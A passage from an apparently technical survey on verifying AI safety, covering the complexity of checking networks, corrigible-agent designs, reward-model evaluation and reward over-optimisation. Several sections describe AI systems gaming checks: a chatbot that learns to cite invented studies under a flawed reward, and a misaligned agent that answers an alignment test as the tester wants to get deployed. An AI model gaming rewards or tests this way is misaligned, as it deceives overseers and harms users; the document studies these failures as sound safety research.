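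The tautology problem, which is known to be coNP-complete, asks whether a logical formula is true for all settings of its variables. For any formula, we can build a circuit that answers correctly on the settings that make the formula true and incorrectly on the rest. This circuit is right on all inputs exactly when the formula is a tautology, so checking whether a circuit is right on all inputs is coNP-hard.

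Unless P equals NP, no method can check every circuit in time polynomial in its size. For a hard 64-bit circuit, the verifier might not be able to do much better than trying every input, which would take 585 years.

Neural networks are also hard to verify. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input that violates a specification written as linear inequalities.

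A small construction shows why. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)", and let x and y be any numbers from 0 to 1. Define a network whose output is the sum of

- ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 0 when x or y is 1,
- ReLU(x − y), which, for inputs of 0 or 1, is 0 when x is 0 or y is 1,
- x − ReLU(2x − 1) and y − ReLU(2y − 1), which are 0 only when x and y are exactly 0 or 1.

| x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|
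| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The output is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs make the formula true. If the specification requires the output to always be above 0, finding a violation means finding inputs that make the formula true. Deciding whether such inputs exist is a standard NP-complete problem when each bracket has three terms.

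The problem is also in NP. If we know which ReLUs are active for a violating input, we can treat the network as a linear function and find such an input quickly with linear programming. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of activity. Melo and colleagues suggest listing, instead of all inputs, the regions where a network is linear, though the number of regions can also grow very quickly.

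Katz and colleagues' method considered a ReLU's two cases, active and inactive, separately only when it had to. They tested it on networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools have verified some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for narrow properties such as whether slight changes to one picture can change its label. For these tools, a network's size often matters less than how many of its ReLUs could be either active or inactive within the range of inputs being checked. Chatbots are also hard to verify because nobody knows how to write "gives sound medical advice" as linear inequalities on the output.

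Cryptographic results also limit what inspection can reveal, since a program's creator can hide behaviour that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find.

### Environments with short descriptions

An agent's safety also depends on its environment. If a Markov decision process lists every state and probability, a verifier can compute a policy's return by solving one linear equation per state together, in time polynomial in the length of the list. But suppose the delivery robot's situation consists of 64 yes-or-no facts, such as which doors are open and which parcels have arrived. A few pages of rules can describe how each fact changes, but the full list would have 2⁶⁴ states.

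Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether a plan succeeds with at least a given probability is PP-complete for simple plans without loops and PSPACE-complete for plans with loops. A problem is in the class PP if it amounts to deciding whether at least half of all possible sequences of coin tosses lead a program to answer "yes". Deciding this exactly can require counting an exponential number of sequences.

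These results concern exact thresholds. If the verifier can simulate the environment and an error of one percentage point is acceptable, about 18,000 simulated runs are enough for 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states, but detecting rare failures takes many more runs.

### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying the safety of capable AI systems is coNP-complete even if some failures are acceptable. The proof is the reduction from the tautology problem described above. It assumes that the system can compute any yes-or-no function of m input bits and that the tolerated failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, the failure rate of a system that fails on just one input.

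The result depends mostly on the second assumption. A tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ allows no failures, so the verifier still has to show that the system is safe on every input. For 64-bit inputs, the tolerance would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Yao suggests that society will demand a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ and says this is well inside the intractable region. But at that tolerance, the theorem covers only inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all of those in about half a second.

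| Tolerated failure rate | Longest inputs the theorem covers | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 19 bits | 0.0005 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 29 bits | 0.5 seconds |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 49 bits | 6.5 days |
| 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 64 bits | 585 years |

About 3 billion random tests can distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails on more than one in a billion inputs, however long the inputs are. Deciding exactly whether a system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ can still be very hard, but only because some systems have failure rates extremely close to that threshold.

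Yao notes that even a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per decision may be too high, because a system that makes a thousand decisions a second would fail about once every 11.6 days. Yao also defends worst-case analysis, arguing that a capable AI system may search for the rare inputs on which it can cause harm, which is a good reason to distrust average failure rates.

However, the theorem is worst-case in a second sense, because it shows that some systems are hard to verify without showing that the systems developers build are among them. Even if an architecture can express every function of 64 bits, training may produce one that has a short safety proof. Developers can also look for designs that are easy to verify, though they have little reason to expect ordinary training to produce one by accident.

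Another of the paper's theorems, that robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero (occupy no volume in the space of possible parameters), is hard to reconcile with its assumption that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. Under that assumption, any network that exceeds the required margin stays safe after any small enough change to its parameters, so the safe networks around it occupy some volume. In the paper's simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies met the safety threshold.

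### An agent designed to accept correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a restricted design with limited verification. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The design gives an assistant five objectives in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid side effects and do the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in task reward can justify skipping approval.

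Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and any other action scores −1, telling the truth scores +1 and lying scores −1, avoidable side effects score −1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1.

| Assistant's behaviour | Approval | Off-switch | Truth | Side effects | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, but does as badly as possible otherwise | 7 | 0 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
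| Acts without approval, but does perfectly otherwise | −7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Any assistant that waits scores higher than every assistant that doesn't. Similar comparisons show that an assistant that waits does best by also telling the truth and avoiding side effects. Nayebi proves this for a single decision, whatever the human knows or does. This does not guarantee a good outcome, since a human who always says yes may approve harmful actions.

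In practice, the assistant would have to learn the five objectives from data. For a single decision, the probability of acting without approval, lying or causing avoidable side effects is at most

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the example, they are 1, 3 and 1, so if both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%.

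The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories. A small mean-squared error does not ensure this, because the learned objectives could still be badly wrong on a few rare histories. To apply the theorem, a verifier would need to bound the error on every history, which random tests cannot do.

The extension to several rounds has stricter conditions. The margins must exceed a term that grows with the discount factor γ. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for γ up to about 1/3, and suggests clipping rewards for higher values. But the weights must also stay in order, and all the conditions can be met only if γ is below 1/10, so the assistant must care very little about anything beyond the current round. The bound on failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ below 1/10,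 the bound for ten rounds is more than a billion times the combined error.

### Verifying a limited number of steps

Someone could also tamper with the assistant and overwrite its objectives, so Nayebi asks whether a verifier can check an arbitrary agent after such an attack. Without a time limit, no verifier can do this for every agent, by the same halting-problem argument that proves Rice's theorem.

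The positive result limits attention to the first H steps, where H is at most polynomial in the length of the descriptions of the agent and its environment. The procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate the agent in its environment for up to H steps, and record 1 if it violates corrigibility and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Add random noise to the record to protect private data.
3. Repeat many times with fresh randomness and average the results.
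4. Answer "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

The number of runs depends on the level of privacy and the desired confidence, not on the number of possible states. If each simulated step is quick, the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

This test distinguishes agents that never violate corrigibility from those that do so very often, although Nayebi states that it decides whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. Without the privacy noise, 37 runs are enough to accept every agent that never violates corrigibility and to reject, with more than 99% probability, one that violates it in half of its runs. But an agent that violates it in 10% of runs would also pass 99.7% of the time.

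Deciding whether an agent's probability of misbehaving is exactly zero is coNP-hard. Suppose the environment gives the agent 64 random bits, and the agent misbehaves if those bits make a certain formula false. The probability of misbehaviour is zero only if the formula is a tautology. If exactly one setting of the bits makes the formula false, the probability is 2⁻⁶⁴, which is too small to detect in any feasible number of runs.

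A stricter version of the procedure is more useful. It accepts an agent only after 3 million runs without a violation, which takes 15 billion simulated steps with a horizon of 5,000 steps. The verifier uses the agent's code only to run it, so it gives 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million, the same statistical guarantee as random testing.

Nayebi's procedure does not hide the agent from the verifier, although Nayebi says that developers need not disclose a model's weights to the verifier. In the proof, the developer sends nothing and the verifier runs the test alone, which requires access to the agent. The procedure can still limit what the published result reveals to others.

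The certificate covers only violations that the simulation can detect within H steps. This is a problem for agents that create other agents, because the definition of corrigibility requires all descendants to remain corrigible in every future round. Whether an arbitrary descendant will remain corrigible is again undecidable. A verifier can forbid the creation of new agents or allow only exact copies of an approved design. It can also repeat the audit from the agent's current state every H steps, as long as the agent waits for each result before continuing.

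## Checking a learned reward function with limited data

A verifier who can read an agent's code still needs a specification to check it against. When nobody can write one, developers often learn a reward model from human judgements and train the agent on it. The reward model may be wrong too, and developers can collect only a limited number of further judgements to check it.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

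Developers usually ask people which of two answers is better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into a reward by assuming that a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))),

where R is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the judge is equally likely to choose either answer. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. For an agent that acts over many steps, judges compare two whole runs, and R is the total discounted reward of each run.

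Developers train a neural network to compute R by minimising the sum of −log P(the judge's choice) over all comparisons. If the network gives A a reward 2 higher than B's, the comparison adds 0.13 to the sum when the judge prefers A and 2.13 when the judge prefers B. Only differences in reward affect the sum, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it.

The usual check is to set some comparisons aside and measure the reward model's accuracy, the share it ranks as the judges did. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that most current benchmarks for reward models focus on this accuracy. It is easy to measure because nobody has to train an agent or write down the true reward. However many answers are possible, 1,000 comparisons are enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

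A reward model's accuracy only roughly predicts how well a policy trained on it will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. Language models trained on them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best was trained on the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The 13-point spread among the reward models clearly did not lead to a similar spread among the trained models, though the order of such close scores may be partly due to chance.

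*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures of reward model quality and found that accuracy best predicted how much people liked the trained model. It also found that a reward model's results in its weaker areas predicted this better than its average result did. The paper suggests that a language model can exploit any weak area during training.

### Behaviour does not determine a reward

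Accuracy measures agreement with the judges, and the judges may be mistaken. In the earlier robot-hand experiment, people approved of a hand that only seemed to grasp an object. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would also have rewarded the hand for seeming to grasp it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward and a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, so they can't tell whether someone who keeps losing at chess wants to win but plays badly, or wants to lose and plays well.

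Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Three other explanations also fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and always does what they want.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what they want.

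An agent that has to act without knowing the reward can do very badly. For any reward R, observing the person cannot rule out either R or its negative, −R. A policy's regret is the gap between its return under R and the highest possible return if the true reward is R, or the lowest possible return if it is −R. These two regrets add up to the whole range of returns under R, so at least one of them must be half that range or more.

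Choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour would probably not give the correct reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program can reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The three explanations above add only a few lines to the program for the behaviour, while a realistic account, which separates what people want from the mistakes they make, will probably be longer. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length. These arguments are only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the realistic account could be the shortest.

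Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model is one such assumption. It treats judges' mistakes as random, and most common when two answers are nearly equal in value. If judges consistently prefer longer answers, even when the extra length is worthless, the fitted reward will treat length as valuable.

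Even if the assumption is correct and the data are unlimited, several rewards may fit equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. An example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how a new use can make it harmful. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but an agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

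### Low error and high regret

Suppose now that the judges are always right and the reward model is nearly perfect on the data. Training an agent on it can still go badly, because the agent may end up in situations that were rare in the data. Fluri and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. The error of a learned reward is its average absolute difference from the true reward over the data, as a share of the true reward's range. The theory has a positive and a negative part:

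- If the data give every state-action pair some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret.
- Suppose a policy has high regret, and all the state-action pairs it ever visits make up less than a share ε of the data. Then some learned reward has an error below ε, and the bad policy is optimal for it.

The guarantee in the positive part requires the learned reward function to have a very small average error when there are many pairs. With a million equally likely pairs, each pair has a weight of one millionth in the average. To be sure that the error at every pair is below 5% of the range, developers need an average error below 0.000005% of the range.

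The proof of the negative part uses a copy of the true reward, changed only at the pairs the bad policy visits, which get the highest possible reward. The copy is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, and by at most the full reward range, so its average error is below ε as a fraction of that range. Under the copy, the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

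For example, suppose a chatbot gives four types of answer to a medical question. The reward model scores three types correctly but overrates the fourth, answers that cite an invented study.

| Answer | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but clumsy | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with an invented study | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

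The average error is 0.0011, or about 0.1% of the range. If testers compare random pairs of answers that differ in true reward, the reward model ranks 99.7% of the pairs correctly. About three mistakes in 1,000 comparisons would be hard to notice, because real judges disagree with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the true reward would match only 73% of judgements on pairs whose true rewards differ by 1.

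The policy that maximises the learned reward always cites an invented study. Its true reward is 0, compared with 0.65 for the chatbot that produced the data and 1 for the best policy. If the chatbot that produced the data instead wrote 1,000 answers and kept the one with the highest learned reward, it would still cite an invented study 63% of the time.

The error is harmful because it is an overestimate. If the reward model had instead undervalued a rare type of good answer, the agent would have avoided that type and lost little, as long as other answers were nearly as good.

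More careful optimisation cannot remove the problem entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a lower bound on regret for any method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model. The bound depends on coverage, which the paper measures using the ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy (the one we hope to match) to its probability under the reference policy. Averaged over the target policy's answers, this ratio equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence that appears in the earlier bound on correlated proxies.

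### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Another defect of average error is that it depends on how the reward is written. Doubling every reward can produce a large error without changing which policy is best. Two reward functions that are close to zero everywhere can have a tiny error between them and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

One alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and see how well it does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result may be caused by the training rather than the reward. A good result may also depend on the test environment, as in the example with A, B and C. They therefore propose EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that compares two rewards directly.

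EPIC first removes potential-based shaping, the kind of added reward that never changes which policy is best. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to s′ by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the first term and raises the second term in the brackets by the same amount, so the change cancels. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constant shifts.

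EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimising reward B instead of reward A loses at most

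16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

in return under A, where ‖R_A‖ measures the size of A's rewards. K is a number large enough that neither optimal policy ever makes a transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. With 100 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. If γ is 0.9, the bound then multiplies the distance by 6.4 million times the size of the rewards, so the distance must be tiny for the bound to be useful.

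The chatbot example shows how much the coverage distribution matters. For answers to a single question, EPIC depends only on the correlation between the true and learned rewards. Over the original data, this correlation is 0.995 and the distance is 0.05, although the regret is at its maximum. K is 1,000 because the optimised chatbot gives the rare answer 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data. If all four types of answer have equal weight, the distance rises to 0.55.

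*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's broad coverage can be a problem because it includes transitions unlike those in the learned reward's training data, where the reward's values may be inaccurate. Some of these transitions may be impossible, and errors on those would not matter.

### A distance that tracks regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC's guarantee for a different reason. The guarantee measures the loss relative to the size of the rewards, but a designer wants to know how large the loss is relative to the gap between the best and worst returns, which in some environments is small even though the rewards are large. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

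Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances that take the environment into account:

1. Remove potential-based shaping, and any difference in how a reward depends on the next state that leaves each action's average reward unchanged. One way to do both is to replace the reward by the amount by which each action beats the average result of some fixed policy.
2. Divide by a measure of size to remove scale.
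3. Measure the distance between the two results.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. If a change of policy does not lower the return under the learned reward, its loss in true return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst true returns, is at most a constant times the distance. Some such change always loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

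Up to constant factors, every STARC distance is the angle between the two reward arrows from the proof about hackable pairs. In the example of the delivery robot with three places, Proxy A is 30 degrees from the true reward, and a policy change that keeps Proxy A's return the same can lose half the range of true returns. Proxy B is 60 degrees from the true reward, and the equivalent change can lose three quarters of the range. Both proxies are hackable if the robot can randomise, but the angle also indicates how large the loss of true return can be.

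Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards and 1.7 for two opposite ones. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but the 0.9 alone would not have shown that the true distance was 0.

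Both methods compare the learned reward with a second reward, ideally the true one. Gleave and colleagues concede that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest collecting a large set of human judgements once and using it to build an accurate stand-in. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, then any reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true one. But someone still has to show that the stand-in is that accurate. They also suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and trusting larger clusters of similar models more. This comparison would not reveal a bias that all the judges share.

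### A short test for alignment

A tester may only need to know whether an agent would act as the tester wants. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) shows that a few questions can settle this under strong assumptions. It assumes that the tester knows the true reward, that the true reward and the agent's own reward are both weighted sums of the same known features, and that the agent is rational, meaning it always does what is best under its own reward.

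Suppose a delivery robot's reward is p for each parcel it delivers plus f for each flowerbed it crosses. The tester's own weights are p = 3 and f = −1, and the robot will face only the four choices in the table.

| Choice | Tester prefers | Condition on the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one parcel across one flowerbed, or stay | Deliver | p + f > 0 |
| Deliver one parcel across five flowerbeds, or stay | Stay | p + 5f < 0 |
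| Deliver two parcels across one flowerbed, or stay | Deliver | 2p + f > 0 |
| Deliver one parcel across no flowerbeds, or across two | No flowerbeds | f < 0 |

If we plot the possible weights on a plane, with p on one axis and f on the other, each condition divides the plane in half along a line through the origin. Weights on one side of the line agree with the tester. With more features, the weights that agree with the tester on each condition form a half-space.

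The tester can drop the bottom two choices. If p + f is positive and p + 5f is negative, their difference 4f is negative, so f is negative. Then p must be positive, and so is 2p + f. The remaining weights form a wedge in which the penalty for crossing a flowerbed is more than a fifth of the reward for a parcel but less than the whole reward.

Two questions are therefore enough to determine whether the robot is aligned. A robot with weights 10 and −4 passes because it makes the same choices as the tester, even though its weights are different. A robot with weights 3 and −0.5 fails because it would cross five flowerbeds to deliver one parcel. A robot with both weights at 0 also fails, as it should, because every policy is optimal for it.

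In general, the tester pairs each best action in every state with each worse action in that state. Each pair gives a condition based on the difference between the features the two actions lead to, and the tester uses linear programming to find and remove redundant conditions. An agent that meets all the remaining conditions is certain to act optimally under the tester's reward. The tester can reuse the test on any number of agents.

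In a gridworld example from Brown and colleagues, the reward is +50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. Two questions were enough to check the agent's reward function. One tests whether the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other tests whether it would rather walk on land than in water.

In random gridworlds, tests based on the agent's weights or its preferences between routes were always right. Tests based only on which action the agent would take in selected states made some mistakes. The most accurate of these used a method for choosing instructive examples. Another needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents.

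The method was also tried in a driving simulator where the tester could not write down a reward and only compared pairs of routes. With a simulated tester, one six-question test selected from 100 comparisons classified every agent correctly. With real human judgements, accuracy was 72% in a pilot study.

Another of their theorems shows that two specially built environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. But each of these two "queries" has to return the agent's complete policy, which means an action for every state, so the answers are enormous when the state space is large.

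### When the assumptions fail

The test can miss a feature the tester left out. Suppose the delivery robot also earns a reward for driving fast past a school, and none of the questions involves a school. This feature then has the same value for both options in every question, so the robot passes no matter how much weight it gives to speeding. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as anything a neural network can learn, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain human input and ask for more. This helps only if someone's input involves the missing feature.

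If the agent need not be rational, its answers on a test provide little evidence about how it would act in situations the test leaves out. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish that an arbitrary agent is exactly aligned, even in a small environment, because an agent that acts badly only some of the time may pass every check.

An agent may also behave differently during a test, like the gridworld agent with the supervisor. Whether the agent is being tested is itself a feature, and it has the same value in every test question. Rationality makes the problem worse, because a rational agent with the wrong goals may do best by giving the tester's preferred answers if passing the test gets it deployed. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that agents answer truthfully.

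### Repairing a hand-written reward

Designers who already have a proxy reward can use human judgements to correct it instead of learning a reward from nothing. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It adds a correction, computed by a neural network, to the proxy reward for each transition. The correction starts at zero, and the method repeats four steps:

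1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy, such as an earlier policy or an imitation of human behaviour.
3. Ask which run is better in pairs that contain one of each.
4. Refit the correction to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry model with two extra penalties.

One penalty keeps the correction small on pairs of runs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The other keeps it small on the better run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, so the method tends to fix the ranking by lowering the reward of the worse run, although it can still raise that of the better one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose to favour lowering rewards because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high somewhere. Both penalties fade over time, in case a particular proxy's rewards are too low instead.

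The comparisons test what the optimised policy does, which is where errors do the most harm. In the chatbot example, about three in 1,000 random comparisons reveal the overrated answers. A chatbot trained on the faulty reward cites an invented study in every answer, so it would lose 80% of comparisons with the original chatbot's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version of the method that sometimes compares other pairs of policies to reduce its uncertainty. Total regret after T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. The bound matches, up to a constant factor, the bounds for earlier methods that learn a reward from scratch. It does not cover the simpler version described above, which the experiments used.

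The simpler version guarantees only that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds because the data already include comparisons between the two policies. If the reference policy were better, the corrected reward would have to reflect that, and the agent would have changed its policy. The proof assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each reward, that judges compare every possible pair of runs without mistakes, and that the corrected reward fits all their judgements. The corrected reward is guaranteed to be unhackable only on the set that contains those two policies.

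Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering environments that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. In all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy. After two corrections, it was well ahead in every environment except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. Its final policies were better than the reference policies, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random. Without the two penalties, the results were worse and much less stable.

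These results come from only three training runs per method, and the judges were programs that sampled their answers from the true reward. People would have had to compare whole runs, which in the insulin environment last 5,760 steps each. The corrected rewards could still contain errors. In traffic and the pandemic, training for longer on the corrected reward did no harm, but in insulin dosing it eventually made the patient's results worse.

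## How optimisation finds the errors that checking missed

Reward errors that checking misses do harm only if training leads the agent to them. Suppose one answer in a million fools the grader and gets the top score. An audit of 1,000 random answers has a 0.1% chance of including such an answer. If the developers generate a million answers and keep the one with the highest score, there is about a 63% chance that it fools the grader. The search can cover 1,000 times as many answers because the grader is a program, while the audit needs someone who can tell when the grader is wrong.

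If a fraction p of answers has the flaw, the probability that an audit of m answers misses it and a search over n answers finds it is

(1 − p)ᵐ × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

This is small for common flaws, because the audit catches them, and for extremely rare ones, because the search misses them too. The table gives its maximum over all p.

| Size of the audit | Highest chance that the audit misses the flaw and the search finds it |
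|---|---|
| A thousandth of the search | 99% |
| The same as the search | 25% |
| 10 times the search | 3.5% |
| 100 times the search | 0.4% |

An audit therefore has to be much larger than the search to give real assurance, even against a single flaw that the auditors would always recognise.

### Two kinds of search

Picking the highest-scoring of n answers is called best-of-n selection. It leaves the model unchanged and costs n answers per question. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference policy is

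KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If we rank all possible answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) so that a random answer is equally likely to have any rank, the rank u of the best of n answers has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore makes the very best answers n times as likely. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 12.8 for a million, and each further unit takes almost three times as many answers.

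Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by sampling answers, making the high-scoring ones more likely, and sampling again from the changed policy. It can therefore reach answers that the original policy would almost never produce. Suppose a flawed answer needs three unusual features, each of which appears independently in 1% of answers. Only one answer in a million has all three, so best-of-n selection needs about a million samples to find one. But if each feature alone raises the score a little, reinforcement learning can make them common one after another, and finding each one takes only a few hundred samples.

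A KL penalty limits this search. If training optimises perfectly under a penalty of strength λ, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A one-in-a-million answer then becomes as likely as all the others together if it scores 13.8 × λ more than they do.

### Over-optimisation curves

To measure how the true reward changes as the search goes further, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its scores served as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them, and optimised a language model against each proxy. The true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

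- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection,
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both differ between the two methods, and β shrinks as the proxy reward model gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

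The table uses the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| Answers per question | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

With these values, losing the whole gain would take more answers than anyone could generate. Reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence with the same compute, because without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But it needed a larger divergence than best-of-n selection to produce the same gain or damage. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

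Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the curves turn down. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data but not beyond a certain length. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the proxy as a weighted average of the true reward and a spurious feature. It constructs a case where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the proxy looked predictive on the training data.

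*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can then raise the average true reward by more than

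σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. Even with a perfect ranking of those answers, the policy can only pick the best relevant one, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows slowly with the number of draws. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

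The two limits are equal when K is about log(2pM), so in best-of-n selection the number of answers searched should grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A wider search cannot raise the ceiling, however much computing power it uses.

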